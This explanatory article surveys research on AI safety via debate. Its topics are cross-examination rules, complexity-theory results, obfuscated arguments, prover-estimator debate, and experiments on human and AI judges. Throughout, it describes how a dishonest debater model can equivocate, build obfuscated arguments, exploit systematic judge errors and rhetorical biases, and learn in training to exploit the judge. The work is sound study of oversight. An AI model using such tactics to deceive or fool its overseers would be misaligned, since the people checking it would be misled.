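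### Questioning an earlier copy

Barnes wanted debaters to commit in advance to everything they would rely on. Commitment had already helped the honest player in the digit experiment by Irving and colleagues.

Unlike a digit, which is a single word, an argument about physics can branch in a huge number of directions. Barnes told Filan about considering a rule that debaters list every claim they might need and then use only those claims. The rule was hopeless because nobody can list answers to every question a hostile opponent might ask. Christiano mentioned the problem to Chelsea Voss, who had worked on a similar mechanism in complexity theory. Voss suggested putting the question to a version of the debater who doesn't know what happened afterwards.

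This way, the debaters don't have to write the list. A statement means whatever its writer would have said it meant immediately after writing it, and the opponent can find out by asking. The rules are as follows:

1. A debater picks an earlier claim, objection or cross-examination answer, and writes a question about it of at most 200 characters.
2. The question goes to a copy of whoever wrote the statement, as they were just after writing it. The copy answers in at most 200 characters.
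3. The debater can ask repeatedly, perhaps ten times. The copies can't communicate with one another.
4. The debater can show the judge one question and answer in place of an argument. They choose which answer to show.

The questioning happens outside the main debate, so the judge spends time only on what a debater decides to show.

An ordinary clarifying question lets the live opponent fit the answer to the attack. If the honest debater has already attacked the first step of the iceberg argument, the opponent can say that "the iceberg" means the ice alone. The copy has to choose a meaning without knowing which step is under attack.

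Debaters can also use the copies to establish what they agree on before the main argument begins. They can ask a copy whether a statement is true. If it answers vaguely, its side will have difficulty relying on that statement later, because the opponent can show the judge the answer.

The OpenAI team therefore developed cross-examination in 2019 to address equivocation in debates that already had several rounds, not a failure of single-turn debate. The 2018 proposal by Irving and colleagues didn't include it. The team published it in early 2020, two years before Parrish and colleagues published their single-turn and two-turn experiments.

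### Commit or be caught

Barnes and colleagues illustrate the rules with a debate about prime numbers. The dishonest debater claims that there are nine primes up to 20 instead of eight. The next round narrows the dispute to the numbers up to 10, where the debater claims five primes instead of four. The debater could reach five by counting three primes up to 5 and two more "between 5 and 10". The second count is correct only if "between" includes 5, which the first count already included.

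Before objecting, the honest debater asks a copy to define "between 5 and 10" using the symbols for "greater than" and "less than". Either answer exposes a mistake:

| Does "between 5 and 10" include 5? | Primes in that range | The mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | 5 and 7 | The total counts 5 twice, since it is also among the primes up to 5 |
| No | 7 | There is one prime in the range, not two |

In the example, the copy says that the range starts above 5. The honest debater objects to the count of two and shows the judge the definition. The judge only has to check the numbers from 6 to 10. If the copy had included 5, the honest debater would have attacked the addition instead.

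The iceberg argument works the same way. The honest debater asks whether "the iceberg's displacement" refers to ice and air or to ice alone. If it means ice alone, an increase doesn't imply that the water will spill over, and they attack that step. If it includes the air, they can attack the claim that the iceberg sinks and its displacement increases, because the air escapes instead of sinking with the ice.

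A dishonest debater might try to avoid committing by giving different answers at random. This is where repeated questions help. If each copy chooses one of two meanings independently, with probability *p* for the more common one, the chance that ten answers contain both meanings is

1 − *p*¹⁰ − (1 − *p*)¹⁰.

For *p* = 0.7, the chance that all ten give the common meaning is about 2.8%, and the chance that all ten give the other meaning is negligible, so the honest debater will find a contradiction about 97% of the time.

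| How often copies choose the more common meaning | Chance of a contradiction in ten answers |
|---|---|
| 50% | 99.8% |
| 70% | 97.2% |
| 90% | 65.1% |
| 99% | 9.6% |

The dishonest debater is still vulnerable despite the low figure in the last row. A debater who gives the same meaning 99% of the time has more or less committed to it, so the honest debater can quote that meaning and attack whichever step it makes false. The dishonest debater can no longer wait to see which step is under attack before choosing a meaning.

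Dishonest debaters can still refuse to give a clear answer. Barnes and colleagues hope that the honest debater can rephrase the question to meet any reasonable complaint, and then show the judge that the opponent keeps avoiding it. They admit that some mix of evasion and inconsistency might defeat the mechanism. A judge who doesn't understand the subject may also struggle to tell an evasive answer from a fair complaint about a bad question.

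Letting debaters choose which answer to show creates another risk, because the dishonest debater can choose too. If an honest copy answers carelessly 5% of the time, ten questions have about a 40% chance of producing at least one careless answer, and the judge might see only that one. One reader of the post asked in a comment whether an honest debater could look inconsistent by using the same term in two senses in separate, sound arguments. The reader thought that seeing the context would probably clear this up. That seems reasonable for a term like *x* in algebra, but it depends on the judge understanding the context, which was the original difficulty with the icebergs.

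### Why the rules suit AI debaters better than people

Unlike a person, a language model can be copied partway through a debate, because its next statement depends on its fixed weights and the text it has read. To question an earlier version, developers can run the same model on the transcript up to that point, as many times as they like. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, which set out Google DeepMind's plans in 2025, describes the same procedure as erasing the opponent's memory of the current debate. The opponent then has to say whether a statement is true or false, and the debaters use the answer in the main argument.

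The formal case for cross-examination also relies on the debaters being copies of each other, because the honest debater has to predict the dishonest one's answers to plan an attack. One commenter objected that two copies of a model might not know the same things, since each could spend its effort on its own side of the argument. The reply, given with some uncertainty about the details, was that the copies could share the model's internal activity as well as its weights, as Irving and colleagues had suggested in 2018, or might even be one model that developers consult twice.

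Barnes and colleagues used human debaters, who can't be copied, so they needed substitutes for copying. The first was to go back and replay part of the debate. Suppose the honest debater expects "the iceberg" to mean the ice alone and attacks the step that this meaning makes false, but the opponent then says that it includes the air. The debaters return to the round in which the phrase appeared, the opponent confirms the second meaning, and the honest debater can choose a different attack. If a debate finishes without going back, each side could predict every answer it wanted to use.

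This relies on good faith, because a debater who is about to lose could repeatedly claim to be surprised and keep the debate from ending. The team thought this was acceptable in practice games, as long as the rules gave AI debaters the right incentives without relying on good faith. Barnes and Christiano later asked debaters to tell each other beforehand as much as possible about how they would answer, which should make surprises less common.

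The second substitute used teams of two. Suppose Ana and Ben are the debaters, and their partners are Amir and Beth.

1. Amir and Beth leave the room. Ana and Ben debate, and write notes about what they mean that the judge can't see.
2. Ana suspects that Ben has changed the meaning of an earlier statement to suit the current argument, and challenges his answer.
3. Beth reads the debate and the notes only up to that statement, and answers the same question.
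4. Amir reads the whole debate and sees both answers without names. If he correctly guesses which is Beth's, Ana's team wins.

If Ben has adapted his answer, it will often differ from Beth's in a way that Amir can predict. If Ben has been consistent, Amir should have no basis for such a prediction. Barnes and colleagues had not tested this version when they published it, and readers quickly found problems with it.

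The most serious problem was that Amir would be right half the time by guessing. A dishonest team with a 20% chance of convincing the judge could raise its chance of winning to 50% by making a groundless challenge, even if a wrong guess lost the debate. A challenge would also let Amir read everything while Beth saw only part, so a team might make one just to share information. If each debate allowed only one challenge, the dishonest team could use it early to stop the honest team from using it.

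One reader suggested dropping the guess. Ana would ask a yes-or-no question, and her team would win if Ben and Beth gave different answers. But Ana could pick a question so obscure that two honest partners might well disagree. Ben and Beth could also agree beforehand to answer yes to everything. Another reader proposed reversing the question at random for one of them, so that always saying yes would produce a contradiction. This would restrict Ana to questions that are easy to reverse.

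Barnes and Christiano described a simpler version in December 2020. When a debater asks a cross-examination question, the opponent's partner comes in, reads the debate up to the relevant statement and answers. Nobody has to guess who wrote which statement, and debaters have a reason to write clear notes because their partner will rely on them. A contradiction might still come from a misunderstanding between two honest people. Two runs of the same model don't have that problem, although they can still give different answers by chance.

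### How much the practice debates measured

Barnes and colleagues say that cross-examination "seems to help in practice" and looked promising in several examples. They don't report how often judges were right with or without it, how many debates they ran, or whether any version of the rules reached the 90% target. They had dropped the comparison with baselines, so they had no figures for how much each change helped.

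Such figures would have been hard to interpret anyway, because the team changed the questions, judges and rules as it went along, and the published rules combine simultaneous arguments, recursion and cross-examination. In at least one debate, Barnes played both sides. Barnes told Filan that "experiments" was a "slightly strong" word for the team's work, which was closer to having people play the game and changing the rules when the dishonest debater won.

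This makes the debates good evidence that certain tricks exist. One clear case is enough to show that a dishonest debater can use the word "displacement" to avoid being caught, regardless of how many judges fell for it. The debates are much weaker evidence about how common such tricks are, or how often cross-examination defeats them.

In *Looking for adversarial collaborators to test our Debate protocol* (August 2020), Barnes asked for people who were good at physics and deception to play the dishonest side against trained honest debaters. Judges would have five minutes to decide the final round. Barnes wanted volunteers who believed that a dishonest strategy could win, and expected the first few to find flaws in the experimental set-up before finding any in the debate rules. The team had therefore not yet put cross-examination through its hard test, months after publishing the idea.

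The team also chose judges more carefully, because workers from another online platform had made poor decisions, partly through inattention. Candidates now took a short test, on which they had to answer all five critical-reasoning questions correctly and get at least one easy physics problem wrong. This selected people who could follow an argument but would still find the debate questions difficult. Any results would therefore apply to attentive judges rather than to whoever was available.

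Barnes and Christiano list cross-examination as their solution to ambiguity, but again give no accuracy figures. By then they were more worried about obfuscated arguments, in which the honest debater can't find the mistake even if the dishonest debater commits to a clear meaning for every claim.

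## The formal case for cross-examination, and what questioning cannot fix

Besides the physics debates, Barnes and Christiano give a theoretical argument for cross-examination. They say it extends what debate can settle from PSPACE to NEXP, the class of problems where a "yes" answer has a proof that may be exponentially long. A PSPACE computation can run for an enormous number of steps, but its memory can be described fairly briefly. In NEXP the memory can be enormous too, so the debaters can only describe it vaguely, which gives a dishonest debater room to change what the description means.

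### When the judge can't read the memory

Suppose a program runs for about a billion steps and uses a billion bits of memory. Alice claims that it ends by printing 1, but it prints 0. To use the halving method, she has to state what the memory contains at the halfway point. The judge only has time to read a few hundred characters, so she can only offer a summary, such as "half of the list is now in order", which fits a huge number of possible memory contents.

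At the first split, Bob may succeed by asking Alice about one well-chosen bit. After a few more splits, the start, middle and end of the disputed stretch are all summaries. Many exact versions of the middle follow from some version of the start, and many lead to some version of the end, but none does both. Whichever half Bob challenges, Alice can choose a version of the middle that makes that half correct, as the dishonest debater did with "the iceberg".

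Cross-examination lets Bob hold her to one version:

1. Bob, who is himself a copy of Alice, works out what copies of her from the start of the debate would say about any bit of the memory at any step.
2. The more common answer for each bit gives a complete history of the computation, which nobody has to write down.
3. That history leads to a wrong result, so it contains a wrong step. Bob keeps choosing the half that contains it.
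4. After thirty halvings, the dispute is about a single step. One step involves only a few bits, so Alice can state them and the judge can read them.
5. If her bits match the history, the judge can see that the step is wrong. If she has changed a bit to make the step look right, Bob asks copies from the start of the debate about that bit and shows the judge the contradiction.

The copies don't know which step the debate ended on, or what Bob has asked the others, so they can't adjust their answers to fit. Each gives the more common answer at least half the time, so ten questions have a 99.9% chance of producing it at least once. The judge reads a few bits and one quoted answer, although the full history would contain a billion billion bits.

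### Provers who can't confer

This result resembles MIP = NEXP, a classical theorem from around 1990. In an interactive proof, a fast judge questions a prover who has unlimited computing power but may lie. The judge can settle any problem in PSPACE with one prover, and any problem in NEXP with two provers who can't communicate during the questioning.

A prover claims that a map with 2²⁰⁰ regions can be coloured with three colours so that touching regions always differ. A short rule determines which regions touch. If the judge asks a single prover about one region and then about its neighbour, the prover can name a different colour the second time. Two separated provers can't do that, because each hears about only one region. The judge can ask both about the same region to check that they are using the same colouring, or ask each about one of two neighbouring regions to check that the colours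 differ.

Random questions would almost never hit the one place where two colours clash, so the proof of the theorem needs an elaborate encoding that makes any error show up in many places. A debate doesn't need this encoding, because Bob knows where the clash is and can ask about it.

Two provers who answer one question each are enough to reach all of NEXP, so the extra power comes from keeping them apart rather than from questioning them for longer. Cross-examination seems to get its power the same way. If Bob can predict every answer, he could in principle skip the thirty halvings, go straight to the wrong step and ask separate copies for the few bits in that step. With perfect debaters, questions to earlier copies can therefore replace many turns of argument.

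Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher at Google DeepMind, considers cross-examination "a big deal". Reviewing the OpenAI work in 2020, Shah became more optimistic about debate, judging that the team had identified clear problems and given good arguments that its solutions worked. Shah also says the theorems assume that models are capable, not that they already aim to find the truth. But many of the theorems prove only that honesty is *a* winning strategy, not that it is the only one.

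### Debaters with limited computing power

Bob's strategy requires him to know a billion billion bits. In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) write that it is unclear whether debate works at all once both debaters have realistic limits. The paper outlines how a developer might argue that a system trained by debate is safe.

Barnes and Christiano are more pessimistic. They say that if the debaters can run only polynomial-time computations, developers can trust conclusions only for problems in the class MA. For these problems, one prover can write out a whole proof and a fast judge, who may flip coins, can check it without an opponent or any questions. So in the worst case, the theoretical gains from replies and cross-examination disappear when debaters are this limited.

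Barnes and Christiano never expected real debaters to have unlimited power. They hoped a capable model would have clever ways of representing a problem and could unpack just the parts the judge needed to see. But an expert's reasons for believing something can look very different from an argument a layperson could check. A physicist may trust an approach after using it on hundreds of problems, yet be unable to justify it in small steps. They think experts can justifiably be 90% confident about far more questions than those experts could settle with an explicit argument that a layperson can verify.

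One reader suggested that both debaters write out their full arguments in advance, so that each could quote any unsupported passage from the other's. The reply was that this works only if the arguments are short enough to write out. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) explains that, under a similar requirement, a model that writes software would have to document how and why every piece of the code works, in enough detail to answer any plausible criticism beforehand. The debaters could no longer save effort by examining only the part in dispute.

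### Obfuscated arguments

In an obfuscated argument, both debaters know that the conclusion is false but neither can find the mistake. Barnes and Christiano's simplest example uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that cryptographers made by multiplying two large primes. A fast test shows that it isn't prime, but nobody knows an efficient way to find its factors from the number alone.

Suppose Alice falsely claims that a number has no prime factors. She picks a cutoff X so that the number's smaller prime factor is equally likely to be above or below it, then claims that there is no prime factor below X and none above X. Bob knows that one of these claims is false, but he can't tell which without making progress on factoring the number. If he guesses, Alice splits the range he chose again and makes two more claims.

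Cross-examination doesn't help here, because Alice isn't being ambiguous. All her copies will say that there is no factor in a given range and mean the same thing by it. Bob can find out what Alice thinks by questioning her, but she doesn't know where the factor is either.

An argument like this can support any false conclusion F. Alice picks a claim A that neither debater can settle and that has about a 50% chance of being true. She then argues that A is true, and that if A is true, so is F.

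| Alice's claim | If A is true | If A is false |
|---|---|---|
| A | True | False |
| If A, then F | False | True |

Exactly one of Alice's two claims is false, and Bob doesn't know which. She can defend each claim with two more uncertain claims, so that one claim in four is false, then one in eight, and so on. After ten rounds, one claim in 1,024 is false. If Bob picks at random which of two claims to challenge in each round, he reaches the false claim with probability (1/2)¹⁰, or about once in a thousand debates. In the rest, the judge examines a true claim and decides for Alice.

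Bob would need about 710 debates to have an even chance of finding the flaw. At that price, the debaters might as well write out all 1,024 claims and have someone check each one. Random searching works only if the argument contains many false claims:

| False claims among 1,024 | Chance that ten random halvings reach one |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% |
| 10 | 1% |
| 100 | 10% |
| 512 | 50% |

The judge can't distrust every long argument in which nobody finds a mistake, because a correct argument can look the same as a flawed one. A dishonest debater can respond to a sound proof by claiming that it contains an error they can't locate, just as an honest debater might respond to a flawed proof. In both cases the judge sees a complicated argument that one debater defends and the other rejects.

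Barnes and Christiano don't think RSA-2048 itself would be a problem. The honest debater could explain that factoring is hard and that checking their own proof is easy, so failing to find a mistake in that proof means more than failing to find one in the dishonest debater's argument. They worried more about their physics questions, because they could construct obfuscated arguments for all of them. For one question about water squirting from two pipes, Barnes was fairly sure that an argument based on Bernoulli's principle was wrong, but couldn't find the flaw.

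They also mapped out two honest arguments for comparison. Each had about 30 claims with less than half of the argument written out. The debaters' largest disagreement about a final claim was between near certainty and 96%. The judge would often have to be at least 99% confident to side with the honest debater, which is a lot to ask of someone who doesn't know physics.

Another reader suggested holding a debate about whether the argument is obfuscated. Barnes and Christiano agreed that this was the obvious next step. But a physicist's suspicion that an argument is obfuscated might rest only on a feeling that one approach makes a problem messy and another makes it clean, and debate is badly suited to defending that kind of knowledge.

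### Asking for probabilities instead of flaws

Brown-Cohen and colleagues respond by changing what Bob has to do. In prover-estimator debate, he no longer has to find the mistake:

1. Alice, the prover, gives an answer and breaks it into a few subclaims.
2. Bob, the estimator, says how likely each combination of true and false subclaims is. This also gives a probability for each subclaim.
3. Alice picks a subclaim for the next round and says whether Bob's probability for it is too high, too low or about right.
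4. She breaks that subclaim down further and Bob gives new probabilities. If these imply that his earlier figure was wrong in the direction she predicted, she gains points. If it was wrong in the other direction, she loses points.
5. In the last round, a human judgement takes the place of Bob's probabilities.

In the RSA-2048 debate, Bob can say that exactly one of Alice's two claims is false and give each a 50% chance. Alice could gain points only if she knew which probability was too low, and she doesn't. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that for any strategy Alice uses, Bob has one that keeps her average gain from false answers small without needing vastly more computing power than hers.

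Their construction of this Bob requires the correct answers, so it doesn't provide a way to train him. The work he may have to do also rises steeply with the number of subclaims per round, *q*. The bound contains a factor of 2^(3*q*), which is about 33,000 for five subclaims and a billion for ten.

The protocol also makes it harder for an honest Alice to defend a conclusion that depends on every one of many subclaims. Bob can give each subclaim a small chance of being false, and together these chances can make the conclusion look doubtful. No single probability is far off, so Alice gains little by challenging any of them. To rule this out, Brown-Cohen and colleagues require the argument to be *stable*. If each subclaim is wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion must change with probability at most ρε, where ρ should be small.

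If an argument has five subclaims and all of them must be true, making any one false overturns the conclusion. Choosing that one at random gives each subclaim a 1/5 chance of being false, so ρ is 5. If the conclusion instead needs only a majority, and four of the five subclaims are true, overturning it means making two of those four false. Choosing the two at random gives each of the four a 1/2 chance of being false, so ρ is 2.

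The difference grows with each level of the argument. With four levels and five subclaims at each split, there are 625 final claims. Brown-Cohen and colleagues estimate that the number of debates needed before training gets a useful signal is on the order of ρ raised to the number of levels. That is about 625 debates if every subclaim matters (ρ = 5), which is no better than picking at random, but about 16 if ρ is 2.

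Prover-estimator debate therefore suits conclusions that rest on many independent pieces of evidence, such as a scientific claim supported by a large literature, but not long mathematical proofs in which any false step invalidates the result. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that debaters could give machine-checkable proofs for mathematical subclaims and use prover-estimator debate for the rest.

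Buhl and colleagues note that a lack of stability makes the method less useful but not less safe. When an argument is unstable, an honest Alice may fail to establish a true answer, but a dishonest Alice still can't benefit from a false one. An earlier version of the proof defined stability incorrectly, and three researchers who later joined the project found and corrected the error.

Bob never makes an argument of his own in this protocol, so it has many rounds but no rebuttals. The last round includes something close to cross-examination, in which developers run Alice again without the rest of the debate and ask for the specific evidence that the human needs to check.

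### A game that may never settle down

The OpenAI team also suspected that debate with cross-examination has no equilibrium, meaning no pair of strategies where neither side could do better by changing its own. A dishonest debater benefits if all its copies give the same answer, because the opponent then can't show a contradiction. But it also benefits from being unpredictable to the opponent, which is another copy of the same model.

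The researchers compared this to rock-paper-scissors between two teams of two. Suppose teammates can't talk, follow the same instructions, and lose if their moves differ while the other team's moves match. A team told always to play rock loses to a team that always plays paper. Teammates told to choose at random will often choose different moves and lose to a team that always plays rock. Every set of instructions loses to some other set, so a team that keeps adapting to its opponent may never settle on one.

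If this happened in training, debaters might keep switching tactics instead of becoming more honest. Brown-Cohen and colleagues avoid the problem in their analysis by having the prover choose a strategy first and the estimator respond to it, but developers would need a training method that follows that order.

### Mistakes that the judge makes every time

All of these protocols end with the judge deciding a small claim, and a dishonest debater can try to choose one that the judge will get wrong. Suppose a judge is wrong about 1% of such claims. If a debate has 1,024 possible endings, the judge will get about ten of them wrong. A judge who is 99% accurate on randomly chosen claims may then do much worse against a debater who knows which ten those are.

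Voudouris, Witte and Akata examined this danger in *Judge hacking in recursive debate protocols* (2026). As Carro and colleagues summarise their argument, systematic errors could let dishonest debaters win, so what matters is how the judge does on the worst claims a debater can reach. Cross-examination can establish what a debater means by "displacement", but it can't correct a judge who misunderstands how displacement works. Buhl and colleagues assume that human judgements are good enough, and limit their proposal to questions where they expect people to have less systematic bias.

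*AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) tested whether rhetoric could sway human judges. Two AI debaters accused different suspects in a detective story. Each had three turns, including a rebuttal. In some versions, one side used jargon, logical fallacies, extra length or repeated appeals to its opening facts. Across 369 participants, these techniques shifted verdicts by 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them, whether or not it had accused the real culprit. Each technique's separate effect was too uncertain to establish.

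The rebuttals didn't cancel the effect, but they had little chance to, because Liu and colleagues rewrote only the manipulative side's turns. The other side's turns stayed the same, so nobody in the debate could point out the jargon or the fallacy. The researchers also kept only the manipulations that had shifted at least one AI judge. The study is good evidence that judges respond to these techniques, but it doesn't show how well an opponent who noticed them could counter them.

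Voudouris and colleagues suggest using a jury, since people with different biases may not make the same mistakes. Carro and colleagues tried several kinds of jury. When human judges' votes were weighted by confidence, accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it. None of the methods significantly improved the accuracy of AI juries, and seven AI judges were not reliably better than three.

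Discussion made some AI juries worse. In seven-member juries where every judge used the same model, judges in the minority gave up a correct answer 16.5% of the time but a wrong one only 8.6% of the time. In mixed juries, they gave up a correct answer 11.1% of the time and a wrong one 27.8% of the time. Carro and colleagues varied the judges' models and assigned personas together, so it isn't clear which kind of diversity helped.

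Training adds to the problem. Kenton and colleagues (2026) conclude that, with current models and protocols, debaters will learn to exploit the judge unless developers restrict them. Length limits of up to 150 words prevented this in their experiments, but such limits also leave a critic less room to explain a subtle error.

### How repeated questions can hurt an honest debater

A dishonest debater can also keep asking until an honest copy slips, and then show the judge only that answer. If each answer independently contains a slip with probability *s*, the chance of at least one slip in *n* answers is 1 − (1 − *s*)ⁿ.

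| Chance of a slip per answer | At least one slip in 10 answers | At least one slip in 50 answers |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 5% | 22% |
| 1% | 10% | 39% |
| 5% | 40% | 92% |

One remedy would be to show the judge how many copies gave each answer. With ten copies, an honest debater with a 5% slip rate would usually have at least nine matching answers, and if the slips were independent, most of the answers would be wrong only about three times in a million. A dishonest debater switching between two meanings would produce a split closer to seven against three. Showing the counts wouldn't help if the question itself were misleading, because most of the copies might then make the same mistake.

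Human witnesses have a similar problem, since questioning meant to expose false testimony can evidently damage true testimony too. In laboratory studies, Zajac and Hayne found that courtroom-style cross-examination led children to change correct answers, and Valentine and Maras found the same with adults.

A witness remembers earlier questions and may give in after being challenged several times, but each question in a debate goes to a fresh copy that has no record of the others, so pressure can't build up. A single leading question might still push a copy towards the wrong answer, and the honest debater would then need the judge to notice how the opponent had phrased it.

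### Follow-up questions to a single model

AI users usually question one model, with no opponent to point out weaknesses in its argument. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* gives conditions under which they can still limit the risk of accepting a false claim. For each check, they must know an upper limit on how often a false claim would pass, however the model answers, and how reliably they can carry out the check. They must also decide in advance how much evidence to require.

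The evidence score starts at 1. Each time the model passes a check, the user divides the score by the largest chance that a false claim would have passed that check. A failed check ends the review. If the user accepts the claim only when the score reaches 20, a false claim has at most a 5% chance of ever being accepted.

Follow-up questions make the first condition hard to meet because the model's answers influence what the user asks next. The model could draw attention to the sound parts of its argument. The proposed solution is to mix follow-up questions with random checks, using a probability that the user sets before each round. The calculation assumes that the follow-up questions find no errors, so any they do find are extra.

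Suppose a random check catches a false claim half the time and the user carries out 95% of checks correctly. Suppose also that the model always answers adequately when its claim is true, so only the user's mistakes can make a true claim fail.

| Share of rounds with a random check | Checks the claim must pass | Chance that a true claim passes them all |
|---|---|---|
| All | 5 | 77% |
| Half | 12 | 54% |

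Allowing follow-up questions means the user needs more rounds and a true claim has more chances to fail through a simple mistake.

Checks that rarely catch an error have to be repeated even more times. The paper's running example is a model's claim that a conference schedule has no conflicts. If the schedule has 50 requirements and fails only one, checking a requirement at random finds the failure 2% of the time. Even a person who never made a mistake would need 149 passed random checks to keep the risk of missing the failure below 5%, so they would do better to check all 50 requirements. An honest opponent who knew about the conflict could point to it in one turn.

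The paper also reports simulations in which one model answered two sets of difficult questions and another questioned it. For some pairs of models but not others, the answers the questioner accepted without revision were more accurate than the rest.

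## Human judges reading one or two rounds of written argument

The OpenAI team never reported how often its judges were right with and without the new rules. In 2022, a group at New York University made this kind of comparison in two experiments on a far simpler form of debate. Both used reading-comprehension questions from QuALITY, cut down to two answer choices, and people wrote all the arguments. The arguments did not make judges more accurate in either experiment.

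Samuel Bowman, who led the group, wanted to know whether people could reliably answer hard questions about a text of about 5,000 words without spending twenty minutes reading it. A language model would eventually read the text and write the arguments, but the group hired people to do this instead. Bowman (2022) explains in *A Small Negative Result on Debate* that models of the time struggled with long texts, so skilled writers with a good incentive would reveal more about whether the idea could work.

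### Ninety seconds with the story

For the single-turn study, Parrish and colleagues hired 14 experienced writers. Each writer read the whole passage, usually a science fiction story, then argued for one of the two answers in up to 500 characters and picked one to three quotations of up to 250 characters each. Writers earned 10 cents when a judge chose a correct answer they had defended and 50 cents when a judge chose a wrong one they had defended, because wrong answers are harder to defend. The study collected 2,944 arguments about 112 passages, half of them for the correct answer.

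The 194 judges came from Mechanical Turk and had scored at least 90% on a reading test. They could look at the question and the two answers for as long as they liked. Then they started a timer and had 90 seconds with the full passage, in one of three conditions:

- the passage alone
- the passage and both sides' quotations, each of which linked to its place in the story
- the passage, the quotations and the arguments.

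Three judges answered each question in each condition, and no judge saw the same question in two conditions. For each question, Parrish and colleagues picked one of QuALITY's three wrong answers, and they report accuracy for three groups of questions based on the reason for that choice. Most hurried readers had fallen for some of these wrong answers, most careful readers had judged others to be the best decoy, and about half met both criteria.

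| Why the wrong answer was tempting | Passage alone | With quotations | With quotations and arguments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both reasons | 68.0% | 73.3% | 71.7% |
| Fooled hurried readers only | 70.2% | 74.0% | 71.2% |
| Best decoy for careful readers only | 62.5% | 72.3% | 67.7% |

The quotations raised accuracy by 4 to 10 percentage points. Adding the arguments then lowered it by 2 to 5 points. Parrish and colleagues say the arguments had no clear effect, which seems fair, since the drop is small and they don't report testing whether it could be due to chance.

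Judges may not have read the arguments very closely. They took a median of 54 seconds with the quotations and 57 seconds when they also had the arguments. Two full-length arguments total roughly 170 words, which would take most people well over half a minute to read, so judges must have skimmed them or read them instead of searching the story. A longer time limit probably wouldn't have changed much. In a pilot, Parrish and colleagues tried limits of 60, 90 and 120 seconds and found almost no difference, and the small benefit of extra time went mostly to judges who had the passage alone.

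Of the 91 judges who completed a survey afterwards, 51 said they had used the arguments and 21 said they had deliberately ignored them, often after an argument misled them. Neither group was more accurate. Judges who said they read the quotations did better than those who didn't, but this may be because careful people are more likely to read quotations.

Length and quotations also swayed the judges. Ten extra words made them about 1.2 percentage points more likely to choose the answer an argument supported, and each extra quotation made them 4.2 points more likely. Arguments for wrong answers were about as long as arguments for correct ones, so length couldn't have helped judges find the correct answer.

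### Two arguments that never meet

One question in the study is how Pond, a space pilot, showed humility. The correct answer is that Pond didn't expect to be a celebrity at a fashionable bar. The wrong answer is that Pond behaved quaintly at a banquet where the pilot received a gold watch.

The honest writer describes how impressed Pond is by the bar, and how surprised when a woman there recognises the famous pilot. The dishonest writer argues that Pond doesn't care about prestige and wants only enough money to live on. In one of the dishonest writer's quotations, Pond would have preferred "something a bit more tangible in the way of reward" to the watch. Wanting a more useful present isn't obviously humble, but the honest writer never mentions the watch, so the judge has to notice this without help and under a time limit.

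Parrish and colleagues suspected that the arguments failed because they were independent in this way, and that debate might need several turns to help. They had no data on this and left it to future research, though their suspicion fits the theory of blind arguments.

Bowman called the result a "very slight update" towards thinking that debate is hard to use in practice. Paul Christiano commented on Bowman's post that multi-turn debates could probably handle these questions, though they might have to become quite complicated. If they couldn't, Christiano would count that as significant evidence about debate or how people reason. A single turn relies on an extremely careful judge, and Bowman expected several turns to be more forgiving, especially if the judge could influence the debate.

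Beth Barnes, who had tried debates about a short story at OpenAI, was more doubtful. When the question was whether a text implied something, debaters often couldn't say why they believed it did, because they were reacting to style and word choice without knowing which words had persuaded them. Evidence could also be spread over many quotations that each proved little. The honest debater then had to estimate how much each one added and argue that they weren't redundant. Even so, Barnes guessed that the New York experiment had failed simply because one turn of debate wasn't deep enough.

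### Adding a counter-argument

Six months later, Parrish and colleagues published a follow-up. They kept the arguments from the first study and hired new writers to rebut them (ten according to the main text, twelve according to the appendix). A writer saw the passage and both arguments with their quotations, then wrote a counterargument to one of them and could add new quotations. This time, writers defending a correct answer earned 20 cents for each judge who chose it. Writers defending a wrong answer earned 75 cents for each judge who chose it or abstained.

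Parrish and colleagues also chose the judges more carefully. They hired 32 freelancers, giving preference to people such as teachers, writers and lawyers, and kept the 16 who did best in a pilot. Judges gave one verdict on a question after the opening arguments and another after the counter-arguments, with the passage open and up to five minutes for each verdict. In the comparison condition, judges saw the quotations at both stages but none of the writers' prose.

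Five minutes was fairly generous, since in the pilot three quarters of the best judges finished with the opening arguments within 101 seconds, and three quarters finished with the passage within 195 seconds.

Judges answered on a seven-point slider whose middle position meant abstaining. At first, abstaining earned 15 cents, while leaning slightly towards one answer earned 30 cents if that answer was right and cost 5 cents if it was wrong. This was meant to make abstaining the better choice for anyone less than about 60% sure. Judges were more confident than Parrish and colleagues expected, and several said they disliked looking indecisive. The researchers then raised the reward for abstaining to 20 cents and the penalty for leaning slightly towards the wrong answer to 17 cents, which moved the threshold to about 75%.

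The last column below leaves out abstentions and gives the share of the remaining answers that were correct.

| Payment scheme | What judges read | Verdict | Correct | Incorrect | Abstained | Correct when answering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | Quotations only | First | 74.8% | 17.1% | 8.0% | 81.4% |
| Simple | Quotations only | Second | 74.8% | 17.5% | 7.7% | 81.0% |
| Simple | Quotations and arguments | First | 72.8% | 20.4% | 6.8% | 78.1% |
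| Simple | Quotations and arguments | Second | 72.2% | 20.7% | 7.1% | 77.7% |
| Abstaining encouraged | Quotations only | First | 63.3% | 13.7% | 23.0% | 82.2% |
| Abstaining encouraged | Quotations only | Second | 66.7% | 13.7% | 19.6% | 83.0% |
| Abstaining encouraged | Quotations and arguments | First | 60.6% | 13.3% | 26.1% | 82.0% |
| Abstaining encouraged | Quotations and arguments | Second | 64.7% | 13.3% | 22.0% | 82.9% |

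Under the simple scheme, the counter-arguments made no visible difference. Judges who read them went from 72.8% correct to 72.2%, and judges who saw only quotations stayed at 74.8%.

Under the other scheme, correct answers rose from 60.6% to 64.7% after judges read the counter-arguments, but they also rose from 63.3% to 66.7% among judges who saw no arguments at all. Subtracting the second gain from the first leaves 0.7 points for the counter-arguments, compared with a loss of 0.6 points under the simple scheme.

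The share of incorrect answers didn't change under the second scheme. On balance, judges went from abstaining to answering correctly, whether or not they had read any arguments. By the second verdict, all the judges had had more time with the story and seen more quotations from it, and either could explain the change.

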